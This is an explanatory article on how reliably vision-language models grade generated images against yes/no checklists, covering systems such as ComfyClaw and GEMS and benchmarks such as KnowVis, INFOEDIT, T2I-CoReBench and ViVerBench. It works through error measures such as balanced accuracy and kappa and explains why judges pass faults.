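# Vision-language models as judges of their own image generation: how reliable is checklist grading?

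## How does a model grade an image against a checklist?

Text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture, draw single objects well but follow instructions about those objects less well. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Z-Image-Turbo in *GEMS* using GenEval, a standard test of prompt-following. The model drew a single requested object every time, but it got the number of objects right in 73% of cases, gave the right attribute to the right object in 61%, and put objects in the right position in 49%.

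A generated image can look finished and still be wrong, so many systems have a vision-language model check it. This kind of model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In this role it is called a judge, though papers also use "verifier" or "evaluator". The judge usually works from a checklist. A step called decomposition turns the prompt into yes/no requirements, or items, and the judge answers each one from the image. If the answers are good enough, the system accepts the image. Otherwise it revises something and generates another, until an image passes or the budget runs out. This cycle is called a generation loop.

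*COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints the judge's instructions in full, which makes it easy to follow one such cycle in ComfyClaw, a system from July 2026. ComfyClaw runs on ComfyUI, software in which users build an image pipeline by connecting components that load the image model, encode the prompt and decode the finished picture. In ComfyClaw, an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, connects the components. Li and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B-it as the agent, with either Z-Image-Turbo or LongCat-Image generating the images.

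### One turn of the loop

One of the prompts in the paper is "a clock to the left of three glass pigs". The agent builds a pipeline for it, and ComfyUI renders an image. Grading then begins with a call that leaves the image out: the judge receives the prompt alone, with an instruction to break it into specific, observable requirements and to phrase each as a yes/no question. A plausible checklist, invented for illustration, would be:

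1. Is there a clock?
2. Are there exactly three pigs?
3. Are the pigs made of glass?
4. Is the clock to the left of the pigs?

Even a list this short involves choices. Item 2 could be split into two items, one for the presence of pigs and one for their number. Item 3 doesn't specify what to answer when two pigs are glass and the third is china, and item 4 has no clear answer if the pigs are missing. ComfyClaw writes the list once per prompt and reuses it for every later attempt, which saves a call and keeps the attempts comparable. But if the list omits a requirement, no attempt is checked against it.

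The agent is instructed to expand the user's request into a longer prompt for the image model, adding a style, lighting and phrases such as "ultra detailed", and to write a second prompt listing things to avoid. The checklist comes from the user's original wording, so no item tests for details that only the agent added, such as dramatic lighting.

The judge then gets the image, the user's prompt and all the checklist items in a single call, and returns one structured answer. It must answer "yes" or "no" to every item, even in unclear cases such as a pig half hidden behind a clock. The answer also contains a short assessment, a whole-number overall score from 1 to 10, a list of faults and a list of suggested changes. On the scoring guide, 1 or 2 means an image with no relation to the prompt, 5 or 6 means the right subject with significant problems of quality or accuracy, and 9 or 10 means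 a faithful image with few or no flaws. The overall score therefore combines image quality with how well the image follows the prompt, which the checklist already grades.

Each fault comes with a region of the image, a type such as anatomy or texture, a description, a severity and one or more repairs. The repairs come from a fixed list of thirteen, which includes using different prompts for different parts of the image, repainting one area, and loading a small add-on that steers the image model towards better anatomy or lighting.

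The requested format puts the item answers before the overall score. Language models generate text in order, so the judge's item answers can influence its score, and the two are probably not independent readings of the image. The format also has no field for a reason beside each item, although Li and colleagues say the method includes a short justification for every label. If the software cannot parse the combined answer, it makes a separate call for each item and another for the score and the faults.

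ComfyClaw combines the item answers and the overall score into one number:

r = 0.6 × (items passed ÷ items on the list) + 0.4 × (overall score ÷ 10)

In the published run on the clock and the pigs, this number starts at 0.31 and ends at 0.96. Both values fit the four-item list above. Passing one item with an overall score of 4 gives 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.31, and passing all four with an overall score of 9 gives 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.96. This breakdown is inferred from the formula and was not reported.

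Between attempts, the failed items, fault descriptions and suggested changes go into the agent's next instructions. In this run, the agent gave different regions of the canvas different prompts and kept moving the boundary between them until the position, material and count were correct. Some intermediate attempts left out the pigs or the clock entirely and were worse than the starting image.

The loop stops when r exceeds a threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of attempts. It then returns the attempt with the highest r, which may not be the last. Li and colleagues give no value for either limit. They do use a cut-off of 0.9 elsewhere, to separate successful runs from failed ones when the system distils its experience into reusable instructions, which the paper calls skills.

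The formula lets a high overall score make up for a failed item, which a user might not want. On a four-item list, each item is worth 0.15 and each point of overall score is worth 0.04. An image that fails one item but gets a 9 overall scores 0.81, while an image that passes all four but gets a 5 scores 0.80, so the loop would deliver the first image. A failed item is easier to make up for on a longer list, because each item weighs less. With ten items, nine passes and a 9 overall come to exactly 0.90, and the run counts as a success for the skill library even though the image fails a requirement.

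GEMS, a loop built by He and colleagues, has no overall score. One model, Kimi K2.5, writes the checklist, answers it one question at a time, and rewrites the prompt after a failure. The loop ends early only when every answer is yes. Otherwise, it returns the image with the most yeses after five rounds. Nicer glass can't make up for a missing pig in GEMS, but a single wrong "no" makes it reject a correct image. In ComfyClaw, the same mistake on a ten-item list lowers r by 0.06 and may not affect the outcome.

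### Whose work is the judge grading?

People often describe such systems as checking their own work. The phrase covers several arrangements, which differ in how much of the image the judge is responsible for.

In ComfyClaw and GEMS, the model that directs the work grades images that another model drew. Li and colleagues state that they use the agent itself as the verifier, so when Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds the pipeline, it also grades the result. Z-Image-Turbo or LongCat-Image draws the pigs. The judge's printed prompt contains the image, the user's request and the checklist items, but nothing about the agent's plan. Both roles still depend on the same model's reading of the request. If the model takes "glass pigs" to mean piggy banks, that misreading can enter both the drawing instructions and the grading, and the image will pass. However, if the image model adds a fourth pig that nobody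 asked for, the judge has no part in that mistake.

In a unified model, one network both draws images and answers questions about them. *LatentUM* (2026) describes a unified model that grades its own images to produce a training signal. For the prompt "five black teddy bears", the checks are multiple-choice questions about how many bears there are, what colour they are and whether there are any bears. The part of the model that handles understanding gives each answer option a raw score, without writing out an answer. The method converts these scores into probabilities and records the probability of the correct option. If the model splits the probability between "five" and "six", the image gets partial credit, whereas ComfyClaw's judge would have to answer yes or no.

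Other unified models grade themselves more loosely. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) tests image generation over several turns of conversation. In its self-checking procedure, the model assesses whether its new image follows the current instruction and keeps the style and details of earlier turns. If the image falls short, the model uses its own feedback to try again. If it reaches the limit on attempts, the procedure keeps the latest image, whereas ComfyClaw would keep the best-scoring one.

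In *MODUS* (2026), the model generates several candidate images and tries to locate the requested objects in each, instead of answering questions about them. The procedure then selects the candidate with the highest confidence. This confidence often tracks whether the objects are present, along with cues such as their approximate count or location. An approximate count is weak evidence that an image contains exactly the number requested, such as three pigs.

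The image generator and its grader can be the same model to varying degrees. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), a single model uses one set of parameters to draw charts and another to read them and check them against simple questions.

The remaining arrangement uses a separate model as the judge, either inside a loop or as an external evaluator that only measures the final result. Li and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as an external evaluator to answer the questions that make up their benchmark scores. Here too the separation varies, since one of their three agents, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, comes from the same model family as the evaluator. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) names both self-critique and external critique as drivers of progress in these models. It argues that images are high-dimensional and ambiguous, so their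 quality is hard to assess reliably without explicit checking, whether by the generating model or another one.

None of this shows whether a given judge is right. Li and colleagues report better benchmark averages for ComfyClaw with all six pairings of agent and image model, but they report no test of the judge's verdicts against human labels. The gains do not show how often the judge is wrong, because a loop can improve images even with a mediocre judge, provided its verdicts are right more often than chance. They also hired two annotators to rate 2,400 images from 1 to 5 on a scale that combines faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and technical quality. Those ratings compare finished images from different methods and do not record whether the judge's "yes" to "exactly three pigs" was correct.

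In *OmniHarness*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did check the verifier in a related system, which also works through ComfyUI and runs on GPT-4o by default. They deliberately corrupted some of the system's 43 stored workflows and compared the verifier's decisions with independent human judgments. They report that the verifier's accuracy remained high, but warn that wrong verdicts could promote unreliable workflows and suppress useful ones. How reassuring this result is depends on what the accuracy figure measures.

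### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its answer for each item with a second answer, usually from a person, and counting where the two agree and differ. Suppose that people and a judge answer the same 100 items. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Requirement not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
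| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The 10 items in the lower left are false passes, where the judge answered yes to a requirement that the image does not meet. The 4 in the upper right are false failures, where the judge answered no to a requirement that the image meets. Some false failures are hallucinated, meaning the judge describes a fault that is not in the image. For example, it might fail "exactly three pigs" and report a fourth pig behind the clock when nothing is there. If it fails "made of glass" because the glass is frosted, the verdict may be wrong, but the judge has not invented anything. The distinction matters in a loop like ComfyClaw's, where the agent uses the description of the fault to decide what to repair.

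Any rate calculated from these counts needs a stated denominator, because the same errors can look common or rare depending on which one is used. The judge's 10 false passes are half of the 20 unmet requirements but just under 12% of its 86 yes answers. Its 4 false failures are 5% of the 80 met requirements but 29% of its 14 no answers.

Agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same answer, here 86%. It is the easiest figure to understand but also the most likely to mislead, because a judge that answered yes to every item without looking at the image would agree with the people on 80 of these 100 items.

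Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the judge's accuracy on requirements that are met (76 of 80, or 95%) and on those that are not (10 of 20, or 50%), which gives 72.5%. The judge that always answers yes gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Cohen's kappa instead corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each answers yes. In the table, the judge answers yes 86% of the time and the people 80%. By chance, both would answer yes on 0.86 × 0.80 of the items and no on 0.14 × 0.20, so they would agree on 71.6%. They actually agree on 86%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.86 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score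 of the judge that always answers yes.

These measures behave differently when the images change. If the same judge grades a harder batch, in which only 40 of 100 requirements are met, and is still right on 95% of met requirements and 50% of unmet ones, it grades 38 + 30 = 68 items correctly. Agreement falls from 86% to 68% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.40, while balanced accuracy stays at 72.5%. A generation loop can cause this kind of shift by itself. If later attempts meet more requirements, a judge like this one will agree with people more often on those attempts, even though its accuracy on met and unmet requirements hasn't improved.

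Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the general case for the measure. Their subject is judges of language models' outputs, not of images, but the arithmetic carries over. If a share x of requirements is really met, the share that the judge reports as met is

(accuracy on met items) × x + (false passes ÷ unmet items) × (1 − x)

For the judge in the table, a true share of 80% shows up as 86% and a true share of 40% shows up as 68%, so a real improvement of 40 percentage points looks like one of 18. The judge multiplies real differences by 0.45. This factor is called Youden's J, and it equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the real difference between two systems.

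The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 samples, of which 8.3% contain a violation. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the samples without one, while the second catches 57% and passes 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

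They also object to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is to be correct. This objection is persuasive where the truth is known. But the human label for an image is sometimes itself an opinion, for instance about whether frosted glass still looks like glass, and then it is useful to know how far two raters agree beyond chance.

Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is a drawback for anyone building a loop. A judge that is right on 95% of met requirements and 50% of unmet ones scores 72.5%, and so does a judge with those figures reversed. In a loop, the first would miss half of the faults, while the second would catch nearly all of them but send back half of what was already right.

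## How often is a single pass/fail verdict right?

The strongest judges with published tests agree with people on about 91% to 95% of verdicts. They do much worse on requirements that the image fails to meet. In the two studies that allow the calculation, judges pass 13% to 31% of unmet requirements but fail only 2% to 4% of those that are met. Older and smaller judges are less accurate, and on some kinds of item their accuracy is close to chance.

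### From one agreement figure to two error rates

*INFOEDIT* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) tests how well image models edit infographics. A typical instruction is to add three labelled circles at a stated place in a diagram, in the style of the existing ones. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is given the original image, the instruction and the edited image. It passes an edit only if it finds that the model made the requested change and left everything else unchanged. Because the verdict combines these two checks, it is slightly broader than a single checklist item.

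Three experts independently passed or failed 800 edits from each of three image models, and the majority verdict was treated as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it on 92.0% of the edits by GPT-Image-2, 93.4% of those by Nanobanana-2 and 98.1% of those by HunyuanImage-3.0. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same instructions, matched it on 91.4% of the GPT-Image-2 edits and 92.8% of the Nanobanana-2 edits. Over five runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 92.4% and 93.6% on those two sets, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

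The 98.1% is the highest of these figures but the least informative, because Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 3.2% of HunyuanImage-3.0's edits in this benchmark. A judge that failed every edit without looking would agree with the experts about 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn that most of these outputs are clear failures. Of 800 edits, about 26 would be passes, and 98.1% agreement allows about 15 errors, so more than half of those passes could be wrong.

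The opposite happens with a good image model. If 90% of items are truly met, a judge that always answers "pass" agrees with people on 90% of items but catches no faults. A judge that catches 75% of the faults and wrongly fails 3% of the correct items agrees with people on 94.8%, less than five points more.

The share of that second judge's complaints that are false also depends on how many checklist items the images meet. If they meet 900 out of 1,000 items, the judge makes 102 complaints, of which 27, or about a quarter, are false. If they meet half the items, 4% of its complaints are false.

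Figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that, for GPT-Image-2, the judge passed roughly 13% of the edits that experts failed (the false-pass rate) and failed roughly 4% of the edits that experts passed (the false-failure rate). The experts agreed with 91.3% of the judge's passes and 93.1% of its failures, and the judge passed 62% of this model's edits across the whole benchmark. Applied to 800 edits, those figures give 496 passes, 43 of them wrong, and 304 failures, 21 of them wrong. The experts therefore failed about 326 edits and passed about 474. Both error rates are approximate because the 62% comes from all 4,000 edits rather than the 800 that the experts labelled.

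Agreement also fell as the requested edits became larger, from 94.3% on easy edits to 91.2% on medium and 89.0% on hard ones. For inserting elements, "easy" means one new element and "hard" means four or five. An average over mostly easy requests would overstate the judge's agreement on hard ones.

### Verdicts on single items

In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on individual checklist items, using prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For an image of a torii gate at the entrance of a Japanese shrine, the judge checks whether there is a gate-like structure, whether it has the features of a torii, and whether the surroundings look like the entrance to a shrine. The judge also gets notes on what should pass or fail, and sometimes reference photographs, which is more help than the judges in ComfyClaw and GEMS get.

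Annotators labelled the items for 480 images, about 80 from each of six image models. Yu and colleagues compared those labels with four sets of verdicts: two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same settings, one of Gemini 3.5 Flash and one of GPT 5.5. They report accuracy, precision (the share of the judge's failures that people also failed) and recall (the share of people's failures that the judge caught). The false-pass rate is one minus recall. The false-failure rate and balanced accuracy below are calculated from the three published figures.

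| Judge | Agreement | False passes, as a share of unmet items | False failures, as a share of met items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first run | 94.5% | 19.8% | 1.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, second run | 91.7% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% | 26.6% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 91.3% | 30.9% | 2.9% | 83.1% |
| A judge that always passes | 79.4% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

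The last row follows from the same arithmetic, which implies that people failed about 20.6% of the items. All four runs lean towards passing. The judges differ more than the agreement column suggests. GPT 5.5 is three points lower in agreement than the first run of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it misses more than 1.5 times as many faults.

The gap between the two Gemini 3.1 Pro runs is harder to explain. Agreement fell by 2.8 points and the false-failure rate doubled, even though the model, images and settings were the same. Yang and colleagues found no similar change across their five runs. Yu and colleagues say their comparison does not establish a cause. The first run may have overstated the judge's reliability, because half of the 480 images came from a development set that Yu's team had used to refine the judge's instructions.

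Yu and colleagues' judge had 94.5% agreement in one run and 91.7% in a second run under the same conditions, so small differences between conditions should be read with caution. In a separate test, they removed the judge's notes, reference photographs and topic labels, and agreement was 92.5%, which is between the two earlier results. Because repeat runs can differ by nearly three points, one run per condition can't establish whether the extra information improves agreement by two points.

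Yu and colleagues also checked Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 more open-ended prompts, where its verdicts matched people's on 98.4% of the required items. They report only accuracy for this test, not the share of items that were actually met, so it is unclear whether the judge was better on these images or the images had fewer faults to miss.

Errors of this size have little effect on rankings. When Yu and colleagues ranked ten image models with each judge, no model moved more than two places from its position in the original run, and the top two never changed. With GPT 5.5 as the judge, the top three also stayed the same, even though it passed almost a third of the faults. A ranking averages over many items, so if a judge is about equally lenient with every model, much of the leniency cancels out. A generation loop accepts or rejects one image at a time, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.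 A stable leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good enough to run a loop.

### Older and smaller judges

*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is older but compares the most judges. It introduced T2I-CoReBench, a benchmark of crowded scenes in which one prompt may call for 25 objects or give a single subject 20 attributes. Professional annotators labelled images generated by GPT-Image, and the labels went through two further rounds of checking. Sixteen judges then answered the same questions, one per call. They were instructed to answer "yes" only if the image contained clear evidence, and "no" in every doubtful case.

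GPT-Image gets far more of these elements right than wrong, so Li, Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy rather than plain agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the benchmark's regular judge, gives GPT-Image average scores between 73% and 86% in the four categories they tested. The table shows seven of the sixteen judges.

| Judge | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Text | Mean balanced accuracy |
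|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 76.5% | 82.2% | 88.4% | 82.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 83.5% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 76.9% | 78.0% | 85.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 81.9% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.6% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 67.5% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 72.0% | 56.2% | 56.6% | 65.4% | 62.5% |

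Li, Wang and colleagues do not report the rates of false passes and false failures separately, but balanced accuracy determines their sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy of 82.6% means that its two rates add up to about 35 percentage points. If it never failed a correct item, it would pass about 35% of the faults. The sum for the KnowVis judges ranges from 22 to 34 points, so these newer judges did somewhat better, although they had notes to work from and the scenes in T2I-CoReBench are busier. The instruction to answer "no" when in doubt probably also turned some false passes into false failures, which an average of the two rates cannot show.

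Accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of requirement being checked. All the judges in the table are more accurate on objects than on attributes, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct are about as accurate on relations as on attributes, or less so. Yu and colleagues also found Gemini 3.1 Pro weaker on relations between objects, where its agreement with people was 89.3%, compared with 94.5% overall.

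The bottom row of the table matters because people use this small model to score benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct is the external evaluator for ComfyClaw's benchmark scores. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-VL-8B model is also the official judge of GenEval 2, a successor to GenEval. That paper also uses the larger InternVL3.5-38B as a second judge to answer the same questions.

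On attributes and relations, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct is only six or seven percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. At a balanced accuracy of 56.2%, its Youden's J, the fraction of a real difference that shows up in a judge's scores, is about 0.12. If one image model got ten percentage points more attributes right than another, this judge's scores would show a gap of just over one point. The judge would understate a real difference but not create a false one, provided its error rates were the same on both models' images. It may well do better on simpler images than these.

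Size explains only part of the ranking. The "Thinking" version of the same 8B model, which reasons in text before it answers, scores 11 points higher on average. It also beats InternVL3-78B, which is almost ten times as large and scores 62.9%.

### How far people agree with each other

Judges and people disagree partly because people disagree with each other. To measure disagreement among people, Yu and colleagues had five annotators independently label 288 items from 50 of their images. The five were unanimous on 82.6% of the items, split four to one on 10.1%, and split three to two on 7.3%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.766.

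When annotators split three to two, no verdict can match more than three of them. Even a judge that always predicted the majority would therefore match a randomly chosen annotator on only 95.1% of the 288 items, the highest rate any judge could reach. Two randomly chosen annotators match each other on 91.6%, so the 91% to 95% agreement in the KnowVis test looks about as good as a person's.

But the vote counts also show that these judges let more faults through than a second human annotator does, and raise fewer objections. When one annotator fails an item, a second passes it 17.9% of the time, while the judges' false-pass rates range from 19.8% to 30.9%. When one annotator passes an item, a second fails it 5.5% of the time, compared with false-failure rates of 1.8% to 3.8% for the judges.

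How much worse the models are than human annotators at finding faults depends on the labels used as the reference. A single annotator passes only 7.6% of the items that the majority of all five annotators failed. This slightly understates the annotator's error rate, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If one person supplied each reference label in the 480-image test, the first run of Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly as good at finding faults as a second person would be. If several people agreed on each label together, it misses more than twice as many faults as one careful annotator.

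The annotators also disagreed more often about faults. They were divided on 24% of the items that the majority failed, compared with 16% of those it passed. A false-pass rate uses only the failed items, so it is based on fewer and less reliable labels than overall agreement is. Even a unanimous label can be wrong, because five people could all overlook the same misplaced point on a graph.

In the infographic study, disagreement among the experts explains less of the judges' error. Yang and colleagues report 94.0% agreement among the experts on the edits by GPT-Image-2. If that is the average over pairs of experts, each one matched the majority on about 97% of edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it on 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.4%, so both judges would have departed from the majority more than twice as often as an individual expert did.

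*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for charts and dashboards made by AI agents. Its 210 tasks are graded on more than 3,000 criteria, which carry points rather than a pass or fail. Meng and colleagues therefore measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Human graders' agreement with each other was 0.903, which they treat as a practical upper bound for any automated judge. The five automated judges scored from 0.778 (GPT-4o) to 0.821 (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

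In that test, the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.815, slightly below its predecessor. Kappa does not show whether the judges were too generous or too harsh, so these results don't measure false passes. The pattern with rankings appeared here too, with four of the five judges putting the agents in exactly the same order as people did.

Narrow questions probably help people agree. For *TIFA* (2023), an early method of grading images by asking questions about them, annotators rated 800 images from 1 to 5 on how well the whole picture matched its text. Their alpha was 0.67, below the 0.766 for single items in KnowVis. The images and scales differ, so this is only weak evidence that the ceiling is higher for checklist items than for ratings of a whole image.

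### When judges agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so a judge's verdicts can be compared with a second judge's instead. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of hard prompts for leading image models, reports both comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the majority of three annotators on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On the same questions, three vision-language judges agreed with each other more than 96% of the time, which the paper presents as a sign that its grading is robust.

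Gemini 2.5 Flash matches the human majority on 95.3% of questions, so a second judge that always matched the majority would agree with it on only 95.3%. A judge that agrees with it on more than 96% must repeat some of its mistakes. If the second judge is about as accurate as the first, more than half of its errors must fall on the same questions. Agreement between judges can therefore show that a result does not depend on the choice of model, but not that the verdicts are right.

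*GenOlympiad* also shows that a judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on how it is asked. On 117 questions that need what the paper calls evidence grounding, the judge matched people on 68.4% when it answered directly and 91.5% when it used the grounding step. This 23-point difference comes from procedure alone, and it is larger than the gap between the best and worst judges in T2I-CoReBench. It may also help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash looks so much stronger here than in T2I-CoReBench, where it answered every question directly, although raw agreement and balanced accuracy are not comparable.

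A judge's accuracy can decline as image models change. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the original GenEval, which grades images with an object detector instead of a vision-language model. GenEval's verdicts were close to human judgment when it came out but have since drifted far from it, because the detector has not kept up with what newer image models can draw. The GenEval scores for Z-Image-Turbo, including its 73% on counting, are therefore uncertain. GenEval 2 uses harder prompts and a scoring method called Soft-TIFA, which combines judgments on single elements and matches human judgment more closely than whole-image scores such as VQAScore.

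The error rates of vision-language judges could drift in the same way. The T2I-CoReBench figures measure how well sixteen judges read images from one model, GPT-Image. A newer image model may make subtler mistakes, or correctly draw things that an older judge does not recognise, and the published error rates would then no longer apply.

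## What makes a judge pass a fault, or report one that is not there?

Most false passes have one of two causes. In some, the model cannot make out the detail that matters, such as a small object half hidden behind another. In others, the model encodes the detail but answers based on how that kind of object usually looks or what the question suggests. Some of the same causes also produce false failures, which researchers have measured less often.

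### Details a judge cannot make out

*Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* provides the broadest test of what judges can check and introduces a trained judge called OmniVerifier. Twelve domain experts annotated the paper's benchmark, ViVerBench, which has 3,594 questions in 16 tasks. Each question gives the model one or more images with a prompt or a rule. The model answers "true" if the images comply, or "false" with a brief explanation if they do not. Each answer is correct for half the questions, so overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

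Some tasks closely resemble image grading. In the object task, the model decides whether everything in a long prompt is in the picture. For example, one prompt mentions the spire of a second temple behind a pavilion, but the spire is missing from the image. Other tasks resemble image grading less, such as judging whether a path through a maze crosses a wall or whether a piece of LaTeX code would produce the formula shown. The table gives nine of the rows. OmniVerifier-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained as a judge.

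| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OmniVerifier-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 54.0% | 69.6% | 76.3% | 53.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| Attributes | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 59.1% | 71.1% | 94.0% |
| Spatial relations | 53.8% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 74.2% | 98.8% |
| Other interactions | 73.1% | 74.6% | 76.1% | 69.4% | 67.9% | 95.5% |
| Counting | 63.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 91.8% |
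| Physical realism, one image | 71.3% | 77.5% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 51.7% | 92.9% |
| Mazes | 57.0% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 99.7% |
| LaTeX | 75.8% | 87.6% | 79.9% | 74.2% | 91.2% | 70.6% |
| All 16 tasks | 64.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 57.0% | 65.3% | 93.2% |

Mazes are the hardest task. None of the nine leading models in the main comparison scored above 59% on them, while people made almost no mistakes. Counting is the hardest of the tasks that resemble checklist grading, and the best score on it was 69.8%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute the errors on objects and attributes to elements that are small, blurred or partly hidden, and to objects that share attributes. People tend to look at such places again before they answer. The scores probably understate how well these models would do on a single checklist item, because each question covers a whole prompt and one missed detail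 makes the verdict wrong.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) also found a limit on counting, in a simpler setting. Before a larger experiment, Bhatnagar checked two automatic judges, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and an object detector. Both counted accurately up to five objects, but not six or seven, so Bhatnagar left out any prompt that asked for more than five. That limit would allow "exactly three pigs" but exclude "exactly seven pigs."

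Strong judges do comparatively well at checking written text. In ViVerBench, all nine models beat people on LaTeX, where the fault can be a single missing superscript. Text was also Gemini 2.5 Pro's best category in T2I-CoReBench. Text is easier to check than most other requirements because the judge can transcribe it and compare it with the prompt character by character.

### What training changed

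OmniVerifier's training data consists of matched true and false examples made by two automated procedures. In one, GPT-5 writes a true description of only what is clearly visible in a complex image, then changes a detail to make a false description with a known explanation. In the other, the description stays the same and an image model repaints one object. The size of the repainted area is used as a measure of difficulty. The researchers kept only examples that another model, Seed1.5-VL, could usually answer correctly. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 28,000 examples, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct verdicts.

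Training raised this small model's overall accuracy by 8.3 points, putting it just ahead of GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by about 24 points on spatial relations and 20 on objects, but hardly changed on physical realism and fell slightly on interactions such as a sculptor supporting a bust's chin with one hand. The model improved much more at comparing a description with a picture than at reasoning about whether the picture makes sense.

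Separate training runs, each on a single type of data, support the same conclusion. Training only on objects also improved checking of attributes and spatial relations, and training only on spatial relations improved checking of objects. Training on mazes helped with almost nothing else. The researchers suggest this is because maze drawings, with their plain black lines, are too unlike other images. They conclude that one well-made dataset can cover most text-image matching, but that each reasoning task needs its own dataset.

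They also tested the trained judge in a loop of up to ten edits, where it wrote an editing instruction after each "false". With Qwen-Image as the generator, the score on T2I-ReasonBench, a test of prompts that need reasoning, rose from 55.5 to 59.2 with the trained judge and to 57.4 with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On GenEval++, a test of complex compositions, the score rose from 67.5% to 71.8% with the trained judge and to 68.2% with the untrained one. Better judging seems to have made the loop more useful, although the trained model may also have written better editing instructions.

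ViVerBench's main results give only accuracy, so they do not show whether a model more often passes faulty images or fails correct ones. GPT-4o's 54.0% on objects could come from passing almost every image, failing almost every image, or guessing.

### Answering from expectation

Other false passes happen on details that are large and easy to see. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on pictures of familiar things and on altered versions, such as dogs with a fifth leg and the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe.

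One of their questions, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", is almost a checklist item. All five models answered every question of this kind correctly on unaltered images. On altered images, where the right answer was always "no", they averaged only 25.1% correct, and no model reached 30%. As checklist graders, they passed about three quarters of the faults and never failed a correct image, for a balanced accuracy of about 63%.

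Asking for a number instead did not help. The five models counted correctly on 17.1% of altered images, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual number. They were right more often about shoe logos (17.6%) than car logos (0.4%). Vo and colleagues think this is because a logo takes up less of the picture on a car. But small size cannot explain why models miss a leg on a dog that fills the frame.

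Vo and colleagues also looked for where the information is lost. A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer from them. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy, so the encoded image contained the extra leg and the error probably arose later. Removing the background raised average counting accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, which suggests that familiar surroundings help trigger the usual answer.

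The expectation can also come from the picture. In another test, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. A judge might likewise mistake a china pig for glass if the other two pigs in the picture are glass.

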